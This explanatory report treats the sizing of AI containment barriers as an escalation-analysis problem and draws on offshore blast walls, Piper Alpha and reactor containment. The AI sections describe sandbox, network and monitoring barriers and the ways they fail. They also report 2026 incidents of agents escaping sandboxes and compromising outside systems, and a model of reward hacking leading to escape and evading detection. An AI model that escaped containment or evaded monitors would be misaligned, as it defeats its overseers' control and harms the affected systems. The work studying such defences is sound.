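# Sizing containment and isolation barriers around powerful AI systems from escalation analysis

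## What it means to size a barrier around an AI system

Escalation analysis is a safety engineering method that traces how a first event, such as a gas leak, can spread past one barrier after another until it does serious harm, and estimates the frequency of each path. Engineers use it on offshore platforms, at nuclear reactors and in chemical plants to decide how strong a barrier must be and where to put it. A barrier is anything physical, logical or procedural that stops or slows the spread of an event, such as a fire wall, a relief valve, a software permission or a rule that two people must approve a change. Sizing a barrier means starting from the frequency of harm that a decision-maker is prepared to accept and working back to the strength the barrier needs.

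Developers of advanced AI also use barriers, training and testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running code and using software tools) inside closed-off computing environments. In 2026, models from several developers reached outside systems during tests. OpenAI reported that in July its agents moved beyond their sandbox and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

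### Containment and its barriers

Containment here means keeping an AI system's actions inside the environment its developer assigned to it. Most computer security aims instead to keep out thieves, who may want to steal things like a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An AI agent starts inside, with the computing power, tools and perhaps passwords it needs for its work. A firewall that blocks all incoming connections but lets outgoing ones through freely is therefore a good barrier against a thief but a poor one against an agent. The two concerns overlap where an AI system might copy its own weights to an outside machine. OpenAI (2025) used "containment" differently in an update on its voluntary commitments, applying it to strategies for limiting risks related to possession.

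From here on, "escape" means unauthorised access by an AI system to systems outside the developer's perimeter. An agent that breaks out of its test environment but reaches only the developer's own network has not escaped, though it has come closer.

The innermost barrier is usually a sandbox, a restricted environment for running a program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes typical limits, under which each component sees only part of the file system, reaches only approved network addresses and holds no credentials without an explicit grant. According to the paper, the sandbox must also mediate every relevant effect of the agent's actions. The protection is incomplete if even one helper tool runs outside the sandbox or one channel is unfiltered.

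Sandboxes differ in what they share with the machine underneath. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, separates those that share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls access to the hardware) from virtual machines, which each run their own. In a third group, the boundary is inside a programming language's runtime. A flaw in a shared kernel can expose the host directly, whereas an agent that takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine.

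The network perimeter surrounds the sandbox or virtual machine and controls which outside systems a program may contact. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the protection of the host machine, and the model's access to external systems over the network. A setup can be strict on one axis and lax on another. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how one laboratory combines these controls for its internal agents. Some of those agents may visit only listed websites and use only selected internal tools, and the sandboxes for training and evaluation have no general access to the laboratory's computing cluster. The laboratory recognises that a capable attacker could get out through a misconfigured sandbox.

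Physical disconnection goes further and removes the cable and the radio link. That leaves only the people who enter the room and the media they carry. But an agent without any connection cannot do work that depends on outside services.

Monitoring with shutdown is a different sort of barrier because it lets the event begin and then tries to end it in time. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes both parts in its definition of a sandbox, which is a controlled environment with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture, together with a record of the remaining risk. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot presses on a test load while sensors record the force, and a safety relay trips if the force leaves the permitted range. The relay is as necessary as the sensors, because an alarm that a tired engineer has to read at night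 is a much weaker barrier than an automatic stop, even if both detect the problem equally well.

### From first event to escape

An analysis needs a defined starting point. *Event tree*, a short reference page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an initiating event as a challenge to plant operation. For containment, the initiating event is a sustained attempt by an AI system to leave its assigned environment. An agent that requests a forbidden web page once, gets a refusal and returns to its task has not made a sustained attempt, and counting every refused request would give a very large number with little meaning.

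Escalation is the spread of an event past a barrier to a place where it can do more harm. An event tree starts from the initiating event and branches at each barrier into success and failure, and each end point is given a frequency. NRC uses the example of a parachutist, where the initiating event is the jump. If the main parachute opens, the jumper floats down. If it fails, the reserve either opens or does not, and only the branch on which both fail ends in a casualty. In this report, a branch like that one, an ordered sequence of barrier failures from initiating event to harm, is called an escalation pathway. The branch on which the main parachute fails but the reserve opens is a precursor, an event that passed some barriers but stopped before the feared outcome.

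*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same technique, the event tree, to AI. It pairs the event tree with the fault tree, which works backward from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In practice, each branch of the event tree has a fault tree to explain why that barrier might fail.

Each branch needs a number, usually the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that a barrier fails when something challenges it. The phrase "on demand" is used because much safety equipment stands idle until an emergency. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a driver notices a flat tyre on the road but doesn't notice a flat spare until it is needed. An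 emergency valve can likewise sit broken for months without anyone noticing.

In a table for chemical plants, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers assigns a relief valve a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 100 for screening purposes, and a basic process control system 1 in 10. The values it reports from literature and industry for the relief valve range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, so even for a familiar mechanical device the PFD depends heavily on design, service and maintenance.

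### The basic formula

The escape frequency along one pathway is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the conditional failure probability of each barrier in turn:

F = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here F is the number of escapes per year, f is the number of attempts per year, and each p is the chance that a barrier fails given that the attempt has defeated every earlier barrier. Suppose an AI system makes 10 attempts a year against two barriers, and each barrier fails 1 time in 100.

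| How the attempt ends | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| First barrier holds | 10 × 0.99 | 9.9 |
| First barrier fails, second holds | 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Both barriers fail (escape) | 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.001 |

The result is an average of 0.001 escapes a year, or roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape in any given year, including the first. The developer would see a precursor about once a decade, so it would have very little evidence on whether the second barrier fails only 1 time in 100.

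The arithmetic is easy, but it rests on several assumptions that are harder to establish. The most important is that the second barrier's failure probability is conditional on the first having failed. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, states the underlying rule that the probability of two events both happening is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. An analyst who measures each barrier separately and multiplies the two results is assuming that the barriers fail independently. If they share a weakness, so that the second fails half the time once the first has failed, the result rises from 0.001 to 0.05 a year.

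The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Touzet and colleagues give the counterexample of an attacker who learns from a hundred failed attempts before making the next, so a model that assumes independence underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. Repetition also matters within a single attempt, which can include many tries. If a barrier has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each try, and an agent makes a hundred independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A PFD of 1 in 100 must therefore refer to the whole sustained attempt, and anyone quoting a test result has to say whether it gives the chance of failure per try or over the whole attempt.

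The calculation covers one pathway, but the total escape frequency is the sum over all pathways. If 1 attempt in 1,000 goes through a forgotten connection with no barrier, that would add 0.01 escapes a year, ten times the figure in the table. Improving the two barriers would not reduce that number.

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) models an AI incident as five conditional stages: an agent takes a prohibited shortcut to a better score, gets out of containment, gains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and goes undetected. The authors multiply the five probabilities and run 100,000 simulated cases for each of four sets of controls. Incidents occurred in 2.50% of runs with weak controls, 1.87% with strong network isolation alone, 1.09% with strong monitoring alone, and 0.30% with strong controls of every kind. The authors state that all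 inputs are assumptions and that the percentages are meaningless as forecasts. They defend the ranking, and strong controls of every kind came out best in all 300 trials in which they varied the model's coefficients by up to a quarter.

The advantage of monitoring over isolation deserves more caution. Monitoring strength enters two of the model's five stages and isolation strength only one, so part of that advantage comes from the structure of the chain. The output is also a probability per run. Converting it to escapes per year would require the number of runs in which an agent has the motive and the opportunity, which the study does not establish.

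OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, among other risks, and that part of its approach is still in the early stages. The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

### Strength and placement

A barrier can fall short because it is too weak or because it is in the wrong place. Strength is the easier idea to take from engineering, where, as Paté-Cornell puts it, systems fail when the load on them exceeds their capacity. Load and capacity both have units for a building, but the load on a sandbox has no such unit. It consists of the skill, time and computing power that an agent can use against the sandbox, and all three change from one model to the next.

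Placement concerns where on the pathway the barrier sits and what an agent controls by the time it gets there. If a network filter runs inside the agent's own virtual machine, an agent that takes over the machine also takes over the filter, however well it is written. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) enforce the rules on network use, files and credentials from outside the virtual machine, so the rules still hold after the agent has fully compromised it. The rules therefore count as a second barrier instead of part of the first. They report a loss of under 15% in file-system performance and in response time for small network messages, while network bandwidth fell by half or more, which they consider tolerable for typical agent tasks.

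### Parts that wear out and flaws built in

The standard reliability methods were developed for equipment that degrades. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to the reliability of computer-based safety systems, separates random hardware failures, which come from natural wear, from systematic failures, which have a particular cause in specification, design, installation or operation. A relay sticking with age is a random failure, while systematic failures include a gas detector left in override after maintenance and a valve that closes in every test but lacks the force to close against full process pressure.

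The formula's multiplication suits random failures, which are assumed to be independent of each other, but systematic failures can disable several components at once. A spare part also helps against random failures such as wear, but not against systematic ones such as a design flaw, which a second copy would share.

SINTEF notes that under the international standard IEC 61508, engineers quantify only random failures and treat systematic failures qualitatively. It objects that the resulting figures look too good. Predictive analyses, it writes, often give failure rates ten or more times lower than operators have seen in service, partly because they leave out systematic failures.

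Software does not wear out, so AI containment software fails almost entirely through design flaws. A flaw in a sandbox is present in every copy from the day of release, and the sandbox holds until an agent finds the flaw, then fails each time the agent uses it. It is not obvious what a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of "1 in 100" means in this case. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* addresses this difficulty by asking whether and how the established notions of failure on demand relate to each other for software. One workable reading is that the figure is a judgement of how likely a given attempt is to find a flaw, given the agent's ability and the effort put into removing flaws. On that reading, the PFD depends on both the barrier and the agent, so a sandbox's rating against last year's model does not apply to this year's. Ozer and colleagues similarly observe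 that an escape reflects the agent's own optimisation pressure rather than the random failure of a component. For such cases, physical security has an alternative called the design basis threat, a stated attacker capability that a barrier must defeat however rarely the attack comes.

### The order of the work

The analyst starts with the tolerable frequency, which is the highest yearly frequency of escape that the decision-maker accepts. The analyst then maps the pathways from the assigned environment to the outside and decides where to place barriers, because rating a barrier is pointless if an agent can bypass it. The third step is to estimate how often escape attempts begin. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the yearly number of attempts gives the highest acceptable probability that the barriers all fail in one attempt. For example, if the target is 0.001 escapes a year and there are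 10 attempts a year, the barriers along a single pathway can have a combined failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The analyst then revises the result for an opponent that searches for weaknesses and learns from failure, and finally tests whether the barriers as built meet their rating.

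## How offshore platforms size fire and blast walls

Engineers size fire and blast walls on offshore oil and gas platforms directly from escalation analysis. They estimate how often fires and explosions of each severity would reach a wall, then compare that with a tolerable frequency to find the pressure or duration of fire the wall must survive. British practice took much of its present form after the loss of a platform in 1988, where firewalls rated to resist fire for several hours failed at the first explosion.

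### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, began production in December 1976. Its production deck had four modules in a row. Module A contained the wellheads, module B the equipment that separated oil from gas, module C the gas compressors, and module D the control room and power generators, with the living quarters mostly above it. According to Sylvester-Evans (1990, *Background*), the firewall between C and D had a fire rating of 6 hours, and the firewalls between A and B and between B and C had ratings of 4.5 hours. None of them had a rating for explosion pressure.

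The platform's history helps explain the gap. Occidental, the operator, built it to export oil and added gas treatment from 1978. Macleod and Richardson write in *Piper Alpha* that the original safety design assumed fire was the worst case, and that nobody effectively revisited this assumption when the gas plant brought a risk of explosion. Occidental also put the new plant beside the control room and under the radio room and living quarters.

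On the evening of 6 July 1988, operators on the Piper Alpha platform apparently tried to restart a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its relief valve. The public inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kg of condensate, mostly liquid propane, had probably escaped in module C through a loose cover plate where the valve had been. The explosion broke the firewalls on both sides of the module. On one side it wrecked the control room and cut power and communications. On the other, fragments of the wall fractured pipes in module B, and a crude oil fire started within seconds.

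| Time | Event | Barrier that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Explosion in module C | Firewalls B–C and C–D |
| Within minutes | Burning oil spreads to the deck below | Shutdown valve on the oil export line, which apparently did not close tightly; fire pumps |
| 22:20 | Gas line from the Tartan platform ruptures, releasing about 3 tonnes a second at first | Steel of the pipe, under direct flame and without cooling water |
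| 22:50 | Second gas line ruptures | Same |
| 23:20 | Third gas line ruptures and the platform begins to collapse | Same, then the supporting structure |

Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. The 167 dead included two members of a rescue boat's crew.

The walls were built to resist fire, and *Process Safety*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, states that they could have stopped a fire from spreading. A 4.5-hour rating measures how long a wall resists heat, not whether it can withstand a pressure wave that arrives in a fraction of a second. A sandbox can have the same defect if its builder designed it to contain accidental errors in code and it later holds an agent that is looking for a way out.

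The fire pumps failed for a different reason. Divers had to stay clear of the pumps' underwater inlets, so the crew on Piper Alpha switched the pumps from automatic to manual start whenever divers were in the sea. Diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. On the night of the fire, smoke and flames kept the crew from reaching the pumps, and no water from the platform's own system reached the fire. The pumps' actual probability of failure on demand (PFD) that night was close to 1, regardless of the calculated value. Macleod and Richardson think the system's water might have cooled the gas lines enough to prevent the first rupture, or at least delay it considerably.

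The first explosion also removed several barriers at once, including two walls, the control room and most of the communications. Their failures were not independent, because all of them were next to the gas plant.

### What the Cullen inquiry changed

Lord Cullen's public inquiry sat for 180 days and published its report in November 1990. As a result, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992), by the head of the safety analysis branch in HSE's offshore division, describes two fundamental changes that Cullen proposed.

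One change replaced detailed rules with broad performance goals and let operators choose how to meet them. The other required each operator to submit a safety case, a documented argument that it had identified the hazards, evaluated the risks and put adequate safeguards in place. HSE had to accept the safety case before the installation could operate. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 made this requirement law.

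Cullen left operators some freedom over where to use quantified risk assessment, but he insisted on it for the temporary safe refuge. The refuge is the place where people can gather during an accident and decide whether to fight it, wait or leave, and it includes the routes to and from that place. Most of the Piper Alpha victims had died in the accommodation block, which had not been shown to keep out smoke for any given time. As an initial benchmark, HSE proposed that the refuge should have a stated endurance time of at least one hour, and that the frequency of failure within the stated time should be as low as reasonably practicable and generally below 1 in 1,000 per year.

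Pape's account of that benchmark distinguishes two ways a refuge can fail, and the distinction applies to any barrier. An event can exceed what the refuge was designed for, or something inside the design can go wrong, such as a ventilation intake failing to close when smoke arrives. The failure frequency has to include both. A stronger wall reduces only the first contribution, so a refuge with an unreliable intake is still unsafe however strong its wall is.

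### From a leak to an exceedance curve

For a blast wall, the initiating event is a leak of gas or oil. Analysts count the valves, flanges, pumps and vessels in each area and multiply each count by the leak frequency for that type of equipment. Celnik and Murray (2016), in *Risk-based fire engineering for offshore installations*, name HSE's database of hydrocarbon releases as a typical source of these frequencies. For example, a module with 1,000 fittings that each leak on average once in 5,000 years would have 0.2 leaks a year. Pape considers a company's own maintenance and breakdown records more relevant than industry averages, which may not match local performance.

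After a leak starts, emergency shutdown valves should isolate the leaking section, and a blowdown system should release the gas left inside it in a controlled way, but either can fail. With four combinations of success and failure and three leak sizes, each leak point has 12 scenarios. An installation with 50 to 200 leak points therefore needs 600 to 2,400 calculations of how the release develops over time.

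The next factor is the probability that a leak ignites, which is low because operators strictly control sparks, hot surfaces and other ignition sources. A leak that ignites immediately causes a fire, but if ignition is delayed, a cloud of gas can build up and explode. Celnik and Murray put the frequency of fires several orders of magnitude below the frequency of leaks.

Analysts estimate the load that each ignited leak would put on a particular wall. The most detailed method is computational fluid dynamics, which divides the space into small cells and calculates how gas, flame and pressure move between them. It takes too much computing to run for every scenario, so analysts simulate a selection and use simpler formulas for the rest. The pressure depends partly on the amount of gas, but good ventilation and an open layout reduce it, and obstacles that make the gas turbulent increase it.

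The engineer uses the results to plot an exceedance curve, which shows how often per year a load of a given size or larger is expected at the wall. The curve falls from left to right because the loads of at least 0.5 bar include all those of at least 1 bar. To size the wall, the engineer finds the tolerable frequency on the vertical axis and reads the corresponding load from the horizontal axis.

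### The Norwegian criterion

Norwegian regulation sets the tolerable frequency. Under *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, from Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator, accidental loads with an annual likelihood of 1 in 10,000 or more must not result in the loss of a main safety function. These functions include escape routes, means of evacuation and the muster area (Samdal, 2023, in *JIP*, a collection of reports from an industry project on risk analysis). Because the criterion applies to the function rather than the wall, a wall may bend permanently in an explosion if the people behind it can still get away.

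Under the same regulation, designers can't count any effect of fire water when they calculate design loads for fires or explosions, so a sprinkler system doesn't justify a thinner wall. The wall has to hold even if the pumps never start, as happened on Piper Alpha. A second Havtil rule requires facilities to separate their main areas with fire and explosion divisions, enough distance to prevent escalation, or both.

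Engineers often associate the figure of 1 in 10,000 with NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian industry standard for risk and emergency preparedness assessment. According to Samdal's collection, this is because the regulations refer to the standard in relation to the 1 in 10,000 requirement, the industry took the requirement to mean that numbers were needed, and operators adopted as best practice an explosion analysis method that the standard included only for information. The 2024 edition has binding annexes on assessing the loss of main safety functions and on calculating leaks (Sandøy, 2024, *NORSOK Z-013:2024*), but it does not cover how to set acceptance criteria (Standards Norway, 2024, *NORSOK Z-013:2024*). Havtil's *The Management Regulations* require operators to set their own criteria for major accident risk, including one for the loss of main safety functions.

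British figures cover a wider range. Celnik and Murray say dimensioning loads usually have frequencies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. HSE's *Prevention, Control and Mitigation of Explosions* describes an approach with two thresholds for one structure. The structure should spring back undamaged after an explosion with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year. After an explosion with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, it may be permanently deformed but must not collapse.

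### A worked example

A module with 0.2 leaks a year and an ignition probability of 2%, which is high by Celnik and Murray's standard, has 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 ignited leaks a year. Suppose the simulations show that 10% of these ignited leaks produce more than 0.2 bar at the wall, 2.5% more than 0.5 bar, and 0.5% more than 1.0 bar. A pressure of 0.5 bar is equivalent to about 5 tonnes of weight on each square metre.

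| Pressure at the wall | Share of ignited leaks above it | Frequency per year | Frequency with twice as many leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bar | 10% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 bar | 2.5% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1.0 bar | 0.5% | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |

The curve reaches 1 in 10,000 per year at 0.5 bar, so the wall must withstand 0.5 bar. The chance of a stronger explosion over a 25-year platform life is about 0.25%.

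If the leak frequency doubles, a 0.5 bar wall becomes too weak and a 1.0 bar wall is stronger than necessary. The engineer interpolates between them on a logarithmic scale because frequencies fall by large factors along the curve. The frequency has to fall by a factor of 2 from its new value at 0.5 bar, and it falls by a factor of 5 between 0.5 and 1.0 bar. The required strength is therefore log 2 / log 5, or 0.43, of the way across the interval. This gives 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.7 bar, which is about 40% stronger than the original 0.5 bar wall.

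An error in the leak frequency therefore causes a proportionally smaller error in the wall's required strength. If leaks were ten times as frequent, and the curve continued at the same slope beyond its last calculated point, the wall would have to withstand about 1.2 bar, or 2.4 times the original strength. A tolerable frequency ten times lower would have the same effect, because the required strength depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies.

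All of this depends on the frequency of blast loads falling steeply as pressure rises. If 2% of ignited leaks, rather than 0.5%, exceeded 1.0 bar, the required strength would still be 0.5 bar at the original leak frequency. But doubling that frequency would raise the required strength well above 1.0 bar, because loads above that pressure would occur 1.6 times in 10,000 years. Nobody has measured how quickly the frequency of escape attempts by AI agents falls as the skill and effort behind them rise, so it would be premature to assume that a rough guess at the number of attempts is good enough.

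Engineers can also run the calculation backwards to find the rate of ignited leaks at which a given wall stops meeting the criterion. A wall built for 1.0 bar meets the Norwegian criterion until ignited leaks reach 0.02 a year, five times the assumed rate. An engineer who doesn't trust the leak data can then consider whether a rate that high is credible, which is often easier than defending a single estimate. Pape suggests a similar use of risk assessment for serious rule violations, which are too rare to appear in ordinary equipment data. The analyst calculates how frequent such violations would have to be to change the result.

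### Dimensioning load and design load

The 0.5 bar in the example is the dimensioning load, which comes out of the analysis. The design accidental load is the load the project chooses to build for. It can equal the dimensioning load, but projects have good reasons to set it higher. Celnik and Murray abbreviate the dimensioning load to "DAL", which could also stand for "design accidental load", so anyone reading a platform's documents has to check which load a figure refers to.

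One reason for a margin is that designers fix the layout and the main walls early, before they know the final number of valves and flanges. According to Samdal's collection, early decisions have to include safety margins unless the project controls later changes very strictly. An owner who chooses 0.7 bar at the start can let the leak frequency double during detailed design without having to replace the wall.

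Another reason is HSE's concern that working from limit states puts too much emphasis on the predicted probability of an explosion of a given severity, which it calls highly uncertain. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so HSE may look for cheap strengthening measures whatever the predicted frequency. For example, if moving from 0.5 to 0.7 bar takes little more steel, the curve does not justify stopping at 0.5.

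The design load does not determine how the rest of the structure responds after part of it fails. Havtil's *§ 56 Load-bearing structures and maritime systems* requires load-bearing structures to be robust enough that local damage does not lead to unacceptable consequences, and requires an organisationally independent party to verify the analyses.

### Fire ratings in minutes

Heat takes time to weaken steel, so the exceedance curve for fire usually shows duration on its horizontal axis. Unprotected steel can withstand about 5 minutes in a jet fire, in which gas or liquid burns as it escapes under pressure, and about 10 minutes in a pool fire, which is usually cooler. Celnik and Murray take these figures from a guide to offshore risk assessment.

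With 0.004 ignited leaks a year, the Norwegian threshold again corresponds to the most severe 2.5% of ignited leaks. If 2.5% would keep flames on the wall for longer than 45 minutes, the dimensioning load is 45 minutes. A project that buys walls rated for 60 minutes has chosen a design load of 60 minutes.

The endurance of successive barriers adds up. A fire that burns through a 60-minute wall still needs about 5 minutes of direct jet flame to break an unprotected pipe behind it, so the fire escalates after about 65 minutes if it lasts that long. Shutdown and blowdown help by limiting the fuel that reaches the fire. For fires on risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, Samdal's collection allows designers to count on shutdown valves only if the valves are subject to testing and performance requirements. Its typical reliability requirement is 98% or higher, meaning a probability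 of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 1 in 50.

Celnik and Murray's model treats each pair of fire and target in isolation. It omits escalation to further fires, which a full risk assessment would normally include, and damage from explosions. On Piper Alpha the explosion came first, so a fire model that assumed the walls would last their full rated 4.5 or 6 hours would have been badly wrong. If the same accident can expose a wall to both fire and blast, its ratings for both have to be based on the same scenario.

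### Do explosion models overstate the loads?

Engineers disagree about how far to trust these results. They are plausibly too high, because analysts tend to make pessimistic assumptions when they are unsure. Pape wrote that HSE hoped analysts would do this. Celnik and Murray's fire model uses the shortest possible distance between a leak and its target, and it assumes that a damaged barrier vanishes at the end of its endurance time. Each choice is defensible, but the effects multiply. If the leak frequency, the ignition probability and the share of severe explosions in the worked example were all twice their true values, the whole curve would be eight times too high. The true dimensioning load would be below 0.2 bar, and the owner would have bought a wall at least two and a half times as strong as the criterion requires.

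The models can also underestimate an explosion. In some conditions a flame accelerates until the explosion becomes a detonation, which travels faster than sound and does much more damage. NAFEMS (2018), an association for engineering simulation, reported that no fluid dynamics tool could yet robustly simulate detonations, although some measures could indicate when one might begin. Experts believe that the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, became a detonation.

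Little experimental evidence supported the practice when it began. Catlin (1990) tested one early model against explosions in empty boxes and among evenly spaced obstacles, but made only a preliminary comparison with realistic offshore modules. Catlin also compared the model's predictions with those of a second model for scenarios in Piper Alpha's module C. HSE's *A critical review of post Piper-Alpha developments in explosion science* describes considerable progress in experiments and theory during the following decade.

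Both criticisms can apply to the same curve. Stacked pessimistic assumptions inflate the frequency of ordinary explosions, while a missing physical mechanism leads a model to understate the rarest and most violent ones. Anyone who relies on a very low frequency read from the right-hand end of such a curve will therefore underestimate the risk.

### Why Norway moved to standard loads

The Norwegian industry's more practical complaint was that the analyses arrived too late. By 2017 an industry project had concluded that risk models needed very detailed inputs that did not exist when designers made their main decisions. Analysts also started nearly from scratch each time, even for a platform much like earlier ones. Seven oil companies then sponsored RISP ("risk informed decision support in development projects"), which ran in 2018 and 2019 and published a revised collection of reports in 2023.

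RISP replaces much of the case-by-case calculation with standard methods for proven designs. The project team begins with a structured review of the hazards, in which it checks whether anything about the design is unusual and how good the available knowledge is. If the design lies within the validity envelope, the stated conditions under which a method applies, the team can use a standard load. Samdal's collection includes these examples:

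| Hazard | Standard requirement |
|---|---|
| Process fire near other equipment | No escalation from 250 kW/m² for 2 minutes; no escalation to a fire above 30 kg/s from 350 kW/m² for 15 minutes |
| Process fire threatening escape routes and muster area | Withstand a fire fed by 30 kg/s for 15 to 60 minutes |
| Supply vessel approaching the platform | Withstand a head-on collision at 4 m/s |
| Passing ship | No design load, provided that traffic surveillance, alerts and evacuation procedures are in place |
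| Falling crane boom | No design load; expected no more than 5 times in 100,000 platform-years |

The old frequency criterion still applies indirectly. The standard fire load for escape routes is 30 kg/s, and RISP estimates that a large process module has an initial fire above this level with a frequency of 0.7 in 10,000 per year, just under the Norwegian threshold of 1 in 10,000. Individual projects no longer have to show with their own calculations that they meet the threshold. They comply by being similar to existing designs that meet it.

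The standard loads are therefore only as accurate as the analyses behind them. If the older models overstated explosion loads, new platforms will have walls that are stronger than necessary, and any underestimates will carry over too. RISP relies on conservative choices of scenario and load to maintain the previous level of safety. Its participants had agreed to record disagreements among experts and explain how they dealt with them. The 2019 main report acknowledges that they had not done so, that they had only partly documented the basis for the models, and that some models needed further work. Discussions with trade union representatives had also been postponed.

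The 2023 revision added RispEx, a simple model for estimating explosion loads early in a project, and updated the methods for ship collisions and high-voltage equipment. The revision warns that users may get wrong results if they neglect the conditions for which the model is valid, and it rejects any result that contradicts NORSOK requirements. According to Standards Norway, the 2024 edition of Z-013 refers to RispEx.

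The simplification was possible because the industry had decades of leak records and many completed analyses of similar platforms. But RISP covers only designs with known technology and well-understood hazards, and all other designs need a fuller assessment. Sandboxes for a new generation of AI agents would also need one, because the agents are not a known technology and the ways they might defeat a barrier are not well understood.

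## How reactor containments and high-containment laboratories were sized

Offshore engineers can draw an exceedance curve because platforms leak often enough to leave records. Designers of the first large nuclear reactors had almost no records of the release they feared, and designers of laboratories for dangerous animal diseases have almost none either. Reactor regulators picked one assumed accident, required containments to be built for it, and calculated probabilities only later. Laboratory regulators sort germs into hazard classes. When a US agency tried to calculate the chance of a release from a laboratory, its estimate fell about a thousandfold in two years.

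### One assumed pipe break

A reactor containment is the sealed steel or concrete structure around the reactor. It is the last of three barriers, after the metal cladding of the fuel rods and the steel boundary of the cooling system. The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, part of a 1990 study of five plants, reports that the first two barriers fail one after the other in most meltdowns, so the public depends on the containment.

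In the early 1960s regulators recognised that a severe accident was possible, but they knew little about what one would involve. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Criteria to Accommodate Severe Accidents in Containment Design* (1991) explains that they adopted a "surrogate accident", the sudden break of a large pipe in the cooling system, rather than wait for a long research effort. Designers have based containments on this accident ever since.

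The water in a pressurised reactor is at about 300°C, and much of it turns to steam when the pipe breaks. The designer calculates the peak pressure from the amount of steam and heat released and the space they have to fill. A federal rule of 1971, Criterion 50, requires the containment to withstand that pressure and temperature with "sufficient margin". The margin has to allow for energy sources outside the main calculation, for limited knowledge of accidents, and for how cautious the calculation already is. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR Pt. 50, App. J* (2011) also bases the reference pressure for leak tests on the assumed accident.

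None of this sizing was based on accident frequency. The NRC waited until the 2000s to ask a panel of experts how often such pipes break. In the terms of offshore engineering, regulators chose the design accidental load directly instead of deriving it from an exceedance curve.

The method's weakness is that it uses one load to represent others of a different kind. A designer can meet Criterion 50 with a large, strong building, or with a smaller one that condenses the steam using a pool of water or racks of ice. Both designs can handle the steam from a broken pipe. But a melting core also produces hydrogen, as steam reacts with the hot zirconium around the fuel, and neither water nor ice condenses hydrogen. Two containments that meet Criterion 50 can therefore have very different chances of surviving a meltdown.

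### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission began it in 1972 to advise Congress on the law that limits liability for nuclear accidents, and NRC, which took over the commission's regulatory work, published it in October 1975. Its analysts drew event trees and fault trees for two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They estimated about 1 core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. According to NRC's press release, a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

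Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, especially about the study's Executive Summary, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Hendrie (1979), then the NRC's chairman, reported its findings to Congress. The group praised the method and called the study a substantial advance. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study greatly understated their uncertainty because many of the data were inadequate, the analysts could not quantify common-cause failures (the failure of several barriers through one shared weakness), and some of the statistics were questionable. It also found that the Executive Summary made reactors look safer than the study justified.

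On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the method to rank accident sequences or compare two designs. They could use it for absolute failure probabilities only if the data were adequate and they could either quantify the uncertainty or defend a cautious estimate.

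The distinction makes sense because an error that affects both sides of a comparison cancels out. If an analyst underestimates the frequency of power cuts by a factor of ten, a design that halves the resulting accidents still halves them. The comparison is unreliable if the error favours one side. For example, an analyst who ignores common-cause failures will overrate a design with four identical pumps relative to one with two different pumps.

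The nuclear industry thought the review had criticized WASH-1400's results too harshly. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on earlier reviews by the US utilities' Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), argues that the results were at most too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, and were probably quite pessimistic. The median estimates of core damage in NRC's 1990 study were lower than those in WASH-1400 for both plants, which fits the industry's view. But the owners had improved both plants in the meantime, and the ranges of the two studies overlap considerably.

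The newer study also found accidents that WASH-1400 had missed, although WASH-1400's Executive Summary had a section on how NRC could know that the study had covered all accidents. The seals on the reactor's coolant pumps can fail when they lose their own cooling, and including those failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold.

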